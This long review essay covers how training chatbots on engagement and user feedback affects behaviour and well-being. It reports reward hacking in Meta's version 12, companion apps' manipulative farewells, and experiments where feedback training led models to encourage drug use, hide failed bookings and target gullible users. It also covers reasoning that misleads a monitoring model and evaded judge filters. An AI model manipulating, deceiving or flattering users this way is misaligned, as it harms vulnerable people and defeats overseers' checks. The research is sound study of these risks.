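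These rankings train the main reward model. Smaller models predict user actions, such as continuing the conversation or leaving a thumbs-up. The team uses the scores for rejection sampling on candidate replies from several models, some larger than the one in the product.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts afresh from Llama 3.1 and trains on the selected replies, mixed with safety data, image-generation data and Llama's original training examples. A short round of direct preference optimization (DPO) then fixes urgent safety and style problems. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last and produces most of the increase in engagement. It trains the model only on the next reply in a fixed, partly finished conversation. The reward covers only that reply, although the team measures success over a week.

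In one A/B test of the RL stage, training on conversations with the latest model instead of older ones raised depth (defined below) by 10.6%. In another, switching from an online form of DPO to GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%.

### What the seven-day tests found

Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the characters. For each user, the team takes the share of days in the test week on which that user was active, then averages over everyone in the group. Engagement depth measures how much the active users do:

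breadth = average over all users of (active days ÷ days in the test)

depth = total use in the group ÷ number of users who were active at all

"Use" could be the number of messages sent, for example. The team reports the lift, the percentage by which use in the new version's group exceeds use in the current version's group.

Depth alone can mislead because it leaves out people who stop using the product. Suppose eight users send 5 messages each and two send 50, so depth is 14. If a new version makes four of the light users quit and changes nothing else, depth rises to 20 even though total messages fall from 140 to 120. Breadth would fall, so a developer needs to look at both.

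The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns are win rates, one for conversations with real users and one for internal conversations. A win rate is how often the main reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same message.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
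|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

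Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, although Nie and colleagues report seven. Seven versions improved each measure, but they were not the same seven. Four of those six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both measures. The largest gains, 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, came from different versions. Even so, the method clearly increased use, and gains of this size are large for a product with millions of users.

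Some of the increase came from new features and fixes. Version 9 let characters generate images on request, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the version's whole gain. Version 10 let characters decide for themselves when to send an image. The team also stopped replies from looping endlessly and cut failures to answer Hindi speakers in Hindi from 75% to 1.5% on a hard test set, which gave those users a good reason to stay. Characters broke their creators' instructions in 26.6% of test replies in version 2 and 5.8% in version 8.

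### The failure of version 12

The reward model scored version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time on conversations with real users, the highest rate of any release. But depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. On internal conversations, version 12's win rate under the same reward model was only 43.7%, which means it scored worse than the previous version.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards unfamiliar replies, which the reward model scored unreliably. This is reward hacking, and the fall in depth shows that the training failed even by Meta's own measure of success.

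The team then decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%, and to treat a wide gap between the two rates as a warning. According to the paper, versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but its results by version show 68.1% on user conversations for version 14, which had the best breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and did very well. Only one of the eight releases clearly failed, so there is little evidence for the 65% limit in particular. The gap between the two rates is a more convincing warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

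The team thought version 12 also used too many emojis, so it changed its annotation guidelines and data. A separate experiment showed that correcting the reward isn't always enough. The researchers removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't affect the score, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL. According to the team, the model copies the style of earlier turns, so the conversations used for training need cleaning as well.

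### Why user signals stayed out of reinforcement learning

The team had models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These models' scores broadly agreed with the main reward model's, but the team decided not to use them as rewards in RL because it had found four biases that would make them easy to exploit.

Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and click thumbs-up on the concrete answer that follows. A reward model trained on those clicks makes a credit assignment error within a single conversation: it scores long answers above questions, even when the question made the good answer possible.

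Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, among the thanks and good-nights. The reward model learns to score flattery highly, and Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to roll back GPT-4o. Heart reactions had the same weakness in Meta's general assistant.

The rate of positive reactions varies by activity, for instance between romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can predict clicks fairly well by recognising the activity, without evaluating the reply. It can also use the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who has been happy for ten messages will probably react positively to the eleventh whatever its content, and that reaction is attributed to the eleventh message.

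Better data could reduce all four biases, but even an accurate prediction of clicks would not show whether a conversation helped the user.

Even after this decision, the team still uses predictions of whether the user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling, so these signals still influence SFT. This is a weaker pressure than RL because the model only imitates replies that some model has already written, instead of searching for whatever scores highest. The main reward is based on the choices of annotators whom Meta asked to pick the more engaging reply, and the A/B tests measure use.

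### Use as a stand-in for benefit

Neither Meta paper measured effects on users beyond their reactions and use. Nie and colleagues describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but do not report whether people felt less lonely, slept worse or saw less of their friends. The safety checks look for replies that break rules, so they would not detect a user spending 19% more time with a character than they would like. Each test also lasted only a week, which is too short to show whether a habit formed or the novelty wore off.

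A developer can defend usage as a proxy for benefit on practical grounds. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for improving the prompts of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The method rules out prompts that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, then compares the rest mainly by how many users return the next day. The researchers chose retention over the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, because the app records retention automatically, while surveys burden users and many stop responding. They also point out that a chatbot can't help people who leave after one day, and that Ash's heavier users had shown larger improvements on the PHQ-9.

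The association between use and improvement is reassuring only if more use caused the improvement, and people who are recovering may simply find it easier to keep up with an app. The association was also measured before the chatbot was changed, and a prompt chosen for retention may bring people back in a way that doesn't help them. Repeating the PHQ-9 with a sample of users after each round of changes would test this. Later sections cover trials that measured well-being directly.

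### Why people stay after saying goodbye

Users of companion apps often say they are leaving, so researchers can test whether extra engagement comes from enjoyment by looking at what changes people's minds when they say goodbye and then keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

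The researchers first audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two coders classified the replies to the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, had none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The audit did not include Meta's characters.

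An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether these replies keep people talking. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and the participant could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five increased the time people stayed and the number of messages they sent. The fear-of-missing-out reply, in which Jessie said there was one more thing to say, had the largest effect. Participants who got it sent an average of 3.6 further messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the neutral farewell.

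Participants also rated how much enjoyment, guilt, anger and curiosity Jessie's reply made them feel. The researchers used mediation analysis, which tests whether a reply changed a feeling and whether that feeling predicted staying. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which fits people writing a quick, annoyed response. Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped explain the effects. Because the experiment randomised the replies but not the feelings, these explanations are less certain than the replies' effect on engagement.

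A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence on enjoyment. It compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral one after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. On a 100-point scale, curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher after the manipulative reply, while enjoyment differed by less than 2 points, which was not statistically significant. People who got the manipulative reply stayed much longer, even after only five minutes of chat, but did not expect to enjoy the chat more.

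The messages show that some users also stayed out of politeness. Among 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, users said again that they wanted to leave in about 75% and responded politely in 43%. Some reassured Jessie before going. Meta's continuation signal, another message within ten minutes, would count all of these conversations as successes.

Longer retention tests might catch some of the tactics. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they were to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm. After the fear-of-missing-out reply it was 43, no worse than neutral. If real users behave the same way, a company that watches retention would drop the coercive replies and keep the fear-of-missing-out reply, which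 holds people longest.

In the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. Participants in the final experiment rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they didn't hold it against the app. They were also reading someone else's conversation, where a tactic is easier to see. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a newer summary of the research, adds that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity, so awareness may offer some protection.

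Participants in the experiments were paid, talked to Jessie once and said goodbye when the software told them to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone who had somewhere else to be. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the commercial apps behave as they do because of optimisation for engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. Language models also learn from fiction, in which characters often beg each other to stay, so a companion could learn to do this without being rewarded for it. Of the five apps that used these tactics, Chai used them least often, although it had openly optimised its chatbot for engagement.

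## An experiment in which training on user feedback produced manipulation

De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether training for engagement had caused companion apps' manipulative farewells. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training by taking small open models of 2024 that behaved well and training them on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to encourage drug use, lie about failed bookings and endorse extreme political views. In one setting, even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while still giving the others sensible advice.

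### Simulated users in four settings

In most of the experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four settings, which the researchers call environments.

| Environment | The user's situation | What earns a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Is tempted by a harmful habit, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encouragement to give in |
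| Booking help | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | A reply that doesn't mention the error |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking or skipping medication | A reply that feels good, especially after the user has gone ahead |
| Political questions | Asks for an opinion in words that hint at the user's own | Agreement |

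A second model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. This was usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini for action advice because they found Llama unrealistic there. The rating model's instructions described what the user wanted. Some users with a spending problem, for example, "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". Users who can be led to give good feedback by harmful means are called gameable.

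The assistant replied once in the therapy talk and political questions environments and twice in the other two. In action advice, GPT-4o-mini also estimated the probability that the user would go ahead with the action after the first reply, and the program used that probability to choose the user's decision at random. Users who went ahead then told the assistant how good it had felt.

### Rounds of KTO

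The researchers trained the model with KTO over several rounds. In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment, each from a different opening. The researchers labeled the ten highest-rated conversations thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. One pass of KTO then made the model more likely to give the replies in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to give those in the thumbs-down ones. The updated model talked with new users in the next round.

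KTO relies on random variation between replies rather than a search for harmful strategies. Before training, the model's replies were almost all harmless, except for some in action advice. But a slightly more indulgent reply is more likely to reach the top ten, so the next round starts from a slightly more indulgent model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

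Training stopped when ratings levelled off, and the researchers evaluated the version with the highest rating, as a developer probably would. These are the average ratings when every user was gameable:

| Environment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Action advice | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 |

In therapy talk, a chef who had been clean since an overdose was nervous about a food critic's visit, and the trained model told him that a small amount of heroin was a great idea. In booking help, it told a couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary, although the reservation system was down. At other times it questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or carried on as if nothing had failed. In action advice, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medication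 probably wouldn't matter. When a user asked whether politics sometimes requires violence, it agreed and praised Stalin.

Some of these habits spread to environments a model hadn't trained on. The model trained only on action advice also lied about bookings, which raised its booking rating from 2.9 to 7.7. The model trained only on therapy talk scored 9.6 on political questions, as high as the model trained on those questions. Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters, although the researchers had spent less effort tuning the training of these models.

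### How the model told users apart

Real users in therapy conversations would not all want encouragement, since many people with an addiction would value being told to stop. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with others who rated good advice highly. The model received notes on each user's age, job, history and character traits. The gameable users' traits suggested gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot, while the other users' traits suggested independence.

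An encouraging reply tends to get a thumbs-up from a gameable user and a thumbs-down from an independent one. To raise its ratings with both groups, the model has to base its encouragement on something that distinguishes them, which in this experiment was the notes.

The researchers tested a model trained with users of whom 2% were gameable on two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had yelled at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. Both versions sent the same message asking for help to stop, and they differed only in their character traits. The model praised the independent Mateo for admitting the harm he was doing and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak, that he should yell more often and that his wife should be more submissive.

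The average ratings show the same split:

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The model trained only on gameable users encouraged everyone. Compared with the original model, its ratings were 4.3 points higher from gameable users and 5.4 points lower from the others, so encouraging everyone raises the average rating only if more than about 55% of users are gameable. A model that can tell the two groups apart can raise its average rating by encouraging only the gameable users, however few they are.

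A developer watching average satisfaction would miss the problem. In a population where 2% of users are gameable, the average rises from 6.7 to 7.1, and nearly nine-tenths of that rise comes from users whom the model treats well.

Gameable users received almost the same amount of harmful advice whatever their share of the population. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a forum post about the experiment, suggests that the number of gameable examples may matter more than the proportion. If so, large services are at greater risk, since 2% of 100 million users is two million people.

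Because describing a user as gullible might tell the model whom to manipulate, the researchers also tried other cues, with half the users gameable. In one test, the notes mentioned red objects for gameable users and blue ones for the rest, and the model learned to exploit the gameable users faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful at first with someone described as gullible.

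Other tests removed the notes. The model easily learned to tell gameable users from others when their opening messages were clearly different. When the differences were subtle, it struggled after one message but did better after a second. When the openings were identical, it could still learn by using the user's next message. In these last two tests, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful and, because the cues were weak, so were 20% of those with other users.

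The researchers also had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, the reasoning included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, yet only one of 20 replies advised against it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) reports similar rationalisations after related training, and shows that they could lead a small monitoring model to approve answers it would otherwise have flagged.

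### Safety data and a judge model

As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some environments, but didn't help much even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The added examples were general, so a model could learn to behave well on them while continuing to encourage gameable users.

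The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of those selected for training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

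In therapy talk and political questions, the judge detected most of the harmful conversations, and those that passed were much milder. The trained model still produced harmful replies. A possible explanation, from the forum post, is that the slightly more harmful replies among those that passed still got higher ratings, and the model extrapolated from that pattern to replies the judge would have vetoed. If this is right, a developer would have to remove every clearly harmful example and also make sure that the remaining ratings didn't favour the more harmful of two acceptable replies.

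In booking help and action advice, the judge missed subtler manipulation. Filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and had mentioned a worry about subtitles. After the tool failed, the filtered model didn't mention the failure, but said that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge let many such replies through, even though it could see the error message and had been instructed to count hiding errors from the user as deception. Users may never find out why they were talked out of a booking, although they would discover a false confirmation when they arrived at the restaurant.

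### Scores on standard tests

To see whether ordinary safety tests would catch a model that recommends heroin, the researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's answers, and the second measures how much it changes the model's feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution. The toxicity score is the probability that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

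| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

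The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better on the tests than the original model. Adding safety data to the training improved all three scores but did not make the model much safer in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the tests would have released it with more confidence.

The test questions lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. The researchers expected that adding gullible character traits to the questions would produce much worse scores, but a developer who tries this must already suspect which cue matters. A developer could also have a judge read conversations like those used in training. That would have caught the overt harm in therapy talk and political questions, but not the subtler nudging in the other two environments. Outsiders can't do this check unless the developer shares the data.

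### Model size, role and writing style

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether the result depends on the model and the setting. They adapted three of the environments, leaving out booking help, and made half the users in each gameable. They trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO instead of KTO. They mainly measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to gameable users than to others.

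Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy talk (rank correlation between size and targeting of −0.84) but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). The political result is less certain because it depends heavily on individual models.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot alone removed the link between larger size and greater harm. The correlation came close to the one in therapy talk only after they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but are also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone.

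Safety training explained why the larger models were less harmful in therapy talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions or behave safely became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. But a model's initial behaviour didn't predict how well its safety training would hold. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, initially treated gameable and other users alike, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended up targeting gameable users more than models smaller than it did. Most of the safety benchmarks the researchers checked didn't predict the outcome either, and a sycophancy test predicted it reliably only in action advice.

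The choice of algorithm may also matter. Williams and colleagues' method selected the ten highest-scoring conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply could enter training. GRPO compared five replies to the same request, so it could reinforce only what a model already produced fairly often. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that earlier safety training can therefore act as a buffer. They didn't run KTO for comparison. Each run also used only 600 training examples, and longer training might have weakened this buffer.

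Their results also show that harm wasn't the only way to please gameable users. For therapy talk, the harm score explained only 5% of the variation in ratings from these users, compared with 65% for political questions. Asking the user questions raised ratings in both advice settings, while cautious phrases and referrals to professionals lowered them.

### Would this happen with real users?

Williams and colleagues built the incentive to manipulate into their environments. They instructed the rating model to have gameable users reward encouragement, made the booking tool always fail, and made harmful actions always feel good afterwards. The experiment can't show how often real users give such feedback. But the researchers didn't build in how quickly a safety-trained model learned to exploit it, the model's selective treatment of gameable users, or the failure of the remedies.

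Real feedback is also sparser and noisier than in the experiment, where every conversation was rated and the model was trained on the clearest successes and failures. Companies also combine user feedback with other rewards. These differences would probably make models slower to learn harmful strategies, but the GPT-4o update suggests that they may not prevent it. That update's flattery was easy to notice because so many users received it. If a model flattered only one user in fifty, people comparing screenshots would be much less likely to notice.

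Evidence is mixed on whether simulations exaggerate manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports signs of manipulation in 30.3% of replies to real participants when the researchers explicitly steered the model towards it, and in 8.8% when the steering wasn't explicit. Both rates were higher with simulated participants, which suggests that simulations can overstate the problem. But tactics learned in simulation can also work on real people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models trained to win over simulated audiences became much more deceptive while performing only slightly better, and their product descriptions made real people more likely to buy.

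Williams and colleagues ran no tests on people, citing the cost and the ethical problems of exposing users to such advice. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it, while an assistant with a memory of past conversations has a good deal of information about its user.

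Some users might also exploit the training deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback can lead a model to repeat false information to other users.

None of these studies shows how training on user feedback would affect the much larger assistants in use in 2026. Eshuijs and colleagues found that greater size reduced the harm in one setting and increased it in two, so their results give no simple rule for extrapolating to larger models.

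Training on longer-term outcomes doesn't automatically remove the incentive to manipulate. In action advice, the reward already included how users felt after following the advice, but it was given before any harm appeared. The transplant patient skipped the medication, reported feeling free and rated the assistant highly, long before the body could reject the organ. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to their weak training method and expect better long-horizon training to make manipulation more effective if the feedback can still be gamed.

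## What happened to users in studies that measured later outcomes

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so they could not measure effects on people's lives outside the conversation. Other groups have run experiments with real people and checked on them afterwards, in some cases for a month. People's ratings of an assistant and how much they used it only weakly predicted how they fared. People preferred flattering and warm assistants, but weeks of talking to one did not measurably improve their general well-being, and in one trial it slightly lowered their satisfaction with their social lives.

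The studies use different questionnaires, so they often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ. An effect of 0.2 SD is small by the usual convention. With an effect of that size, a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At 0.1 SD, the figure is 53%.

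### Advice that people rate highly

Personal quarrels are a good test of user approval because people often like being told they were right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; later published in Science) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be at fault. On average, the models answered that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

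Two randomised experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how the sycophantic groups differed from the others. Its first two rows are in points on a 7-point scale.

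| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effects. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason participants were less willing to apologise.

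Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their intentions straight after the conversation, so they don't know whether anyone apologised less. They also couldn't check who had been right in the participants' own conflicts, and some people may have had good reason not to make amends.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In the first experiment, the alternative to flattery was a reply telling people they were wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking a side. In a check with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The outcomes measured were not identical to Cheng's,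 but some of the difference Cheng found may come from the disagreement in one group rather than the flattery in the other.

People may also fail to notice when an assistant's agreement makes them perform worse. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but they rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The sample is tiny, but performance on the task is a firmer outcome than a stated intention. The ratings didn't favour the worse assistant, as they had in the quarrels, but a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

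### Ratings before and after regret

Real users' ratings of Claude show a similar gap. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that could leave people "disempowered", meaning that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, call their partner a narcissist, or write every message they send to a date. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

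In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common kind of severe case, severe distortion of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the rates are approximate.

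To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. When the transcript showed that harm had occurred, ratings were still above average if users had adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs.

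The ratings probably differed because of what users knew when they gave them. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, damaged a relationship and come back to say "it wasn't me", while most people who had adopted a conspiracy theory still believed it. The low ratings for harmful actions are partly circular, since the classifier often identified a harmful action by the user's regret. This circularity does not explain the high ratings for false beliefs.

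These data can't show that users gave a thumbs-up because of the disempowering replies. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Long personal conversations may also attract people who already like the assistant. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may want to defer to an adviser, and that deferring isn't always harmful.

Researchers also tested whether a reward model would pass users' preference for disempowering replies on to an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite such replies. An Anthropic reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness then picked the best reply from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies it picked changed little as the samples grew. The reward model therefore favored these replies less than users' clicks alone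 would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

### Advice that people follow

People can like advice and follow it without ending up better off. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes on a randomly assigned topic. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

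By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People were not much more careful when more was at stake. Over 60% followed advice that an automated grader rated as highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood and well-being into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, perhaps because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. At follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised later well-being by 0.05 points compared with advice without those details, but not above the hobby group's level.

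People who followed the advice improved 0.11 points more than people who didn't, but the same difference in the hobby group was 0.17 points. Without that control group, a developer might take the first difference as proof that the advice worked. Followers in both groups also rated the advice about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. People who are ready to change something may both follow suggestions and feel better anyway. Rewarding an assistant based on users' answers to "did this help?" in a follow-up survey can therefore reward it for having users who were already motivated.

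The advice may still have been useful. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who talked to nobody, and one conversation may solve a practical problem without changing a broad well-being score. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, but this affected only 0.09% of messages.

Self-reports of having followed advice may also be inflated. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, observed a decision directly. Participants talked to a chatbot, another person or nobody, then made a donation decision involving real money. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations didn't differ between the three groups.

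### Three weeks of flattery

It takes more than one conversation to find out whether an assistant changes how people see their friends. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be about to do something unwise, so that agreement could do harm.

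Across sessions, participants found the sycophantic version more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. Over the three weeks, satisfaction with real social interactions averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as before. Participants felt less understood by the chatbot than by humans, by 0.13 points in the sycophantic group and 0.56 points in the neutral group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for part of the sycophantic group's lower satisfaction.

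Participants in the sycophantic group also came 0.37 points closer, on a 7-point scale, to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. Three other main outcomes didn't change: how well other people seemed to understand them, their intellectual humility, and their tendency to rate themselves above others. Longer-term mood didn't differ between the versions either.

The result for social satisfaction needs to be replicated. The researchers preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and the result comes from self-reports on assigned topics. The effect is also too small for most individuals to notice. Still, participants had found the version that did slightly worse on this measure more helpful.

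Letting people choose doesn't solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three versions without labels and pick one to continue with, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Four weeks of adjustable warmth

Besides flattering users, models can please them by trying to build a relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied models that do this by joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. They controlled this behavior with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. They varied its strength by multiplying it by a number, λ. At λ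 = +1 the model was at its warmest, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was an unmodified Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters.

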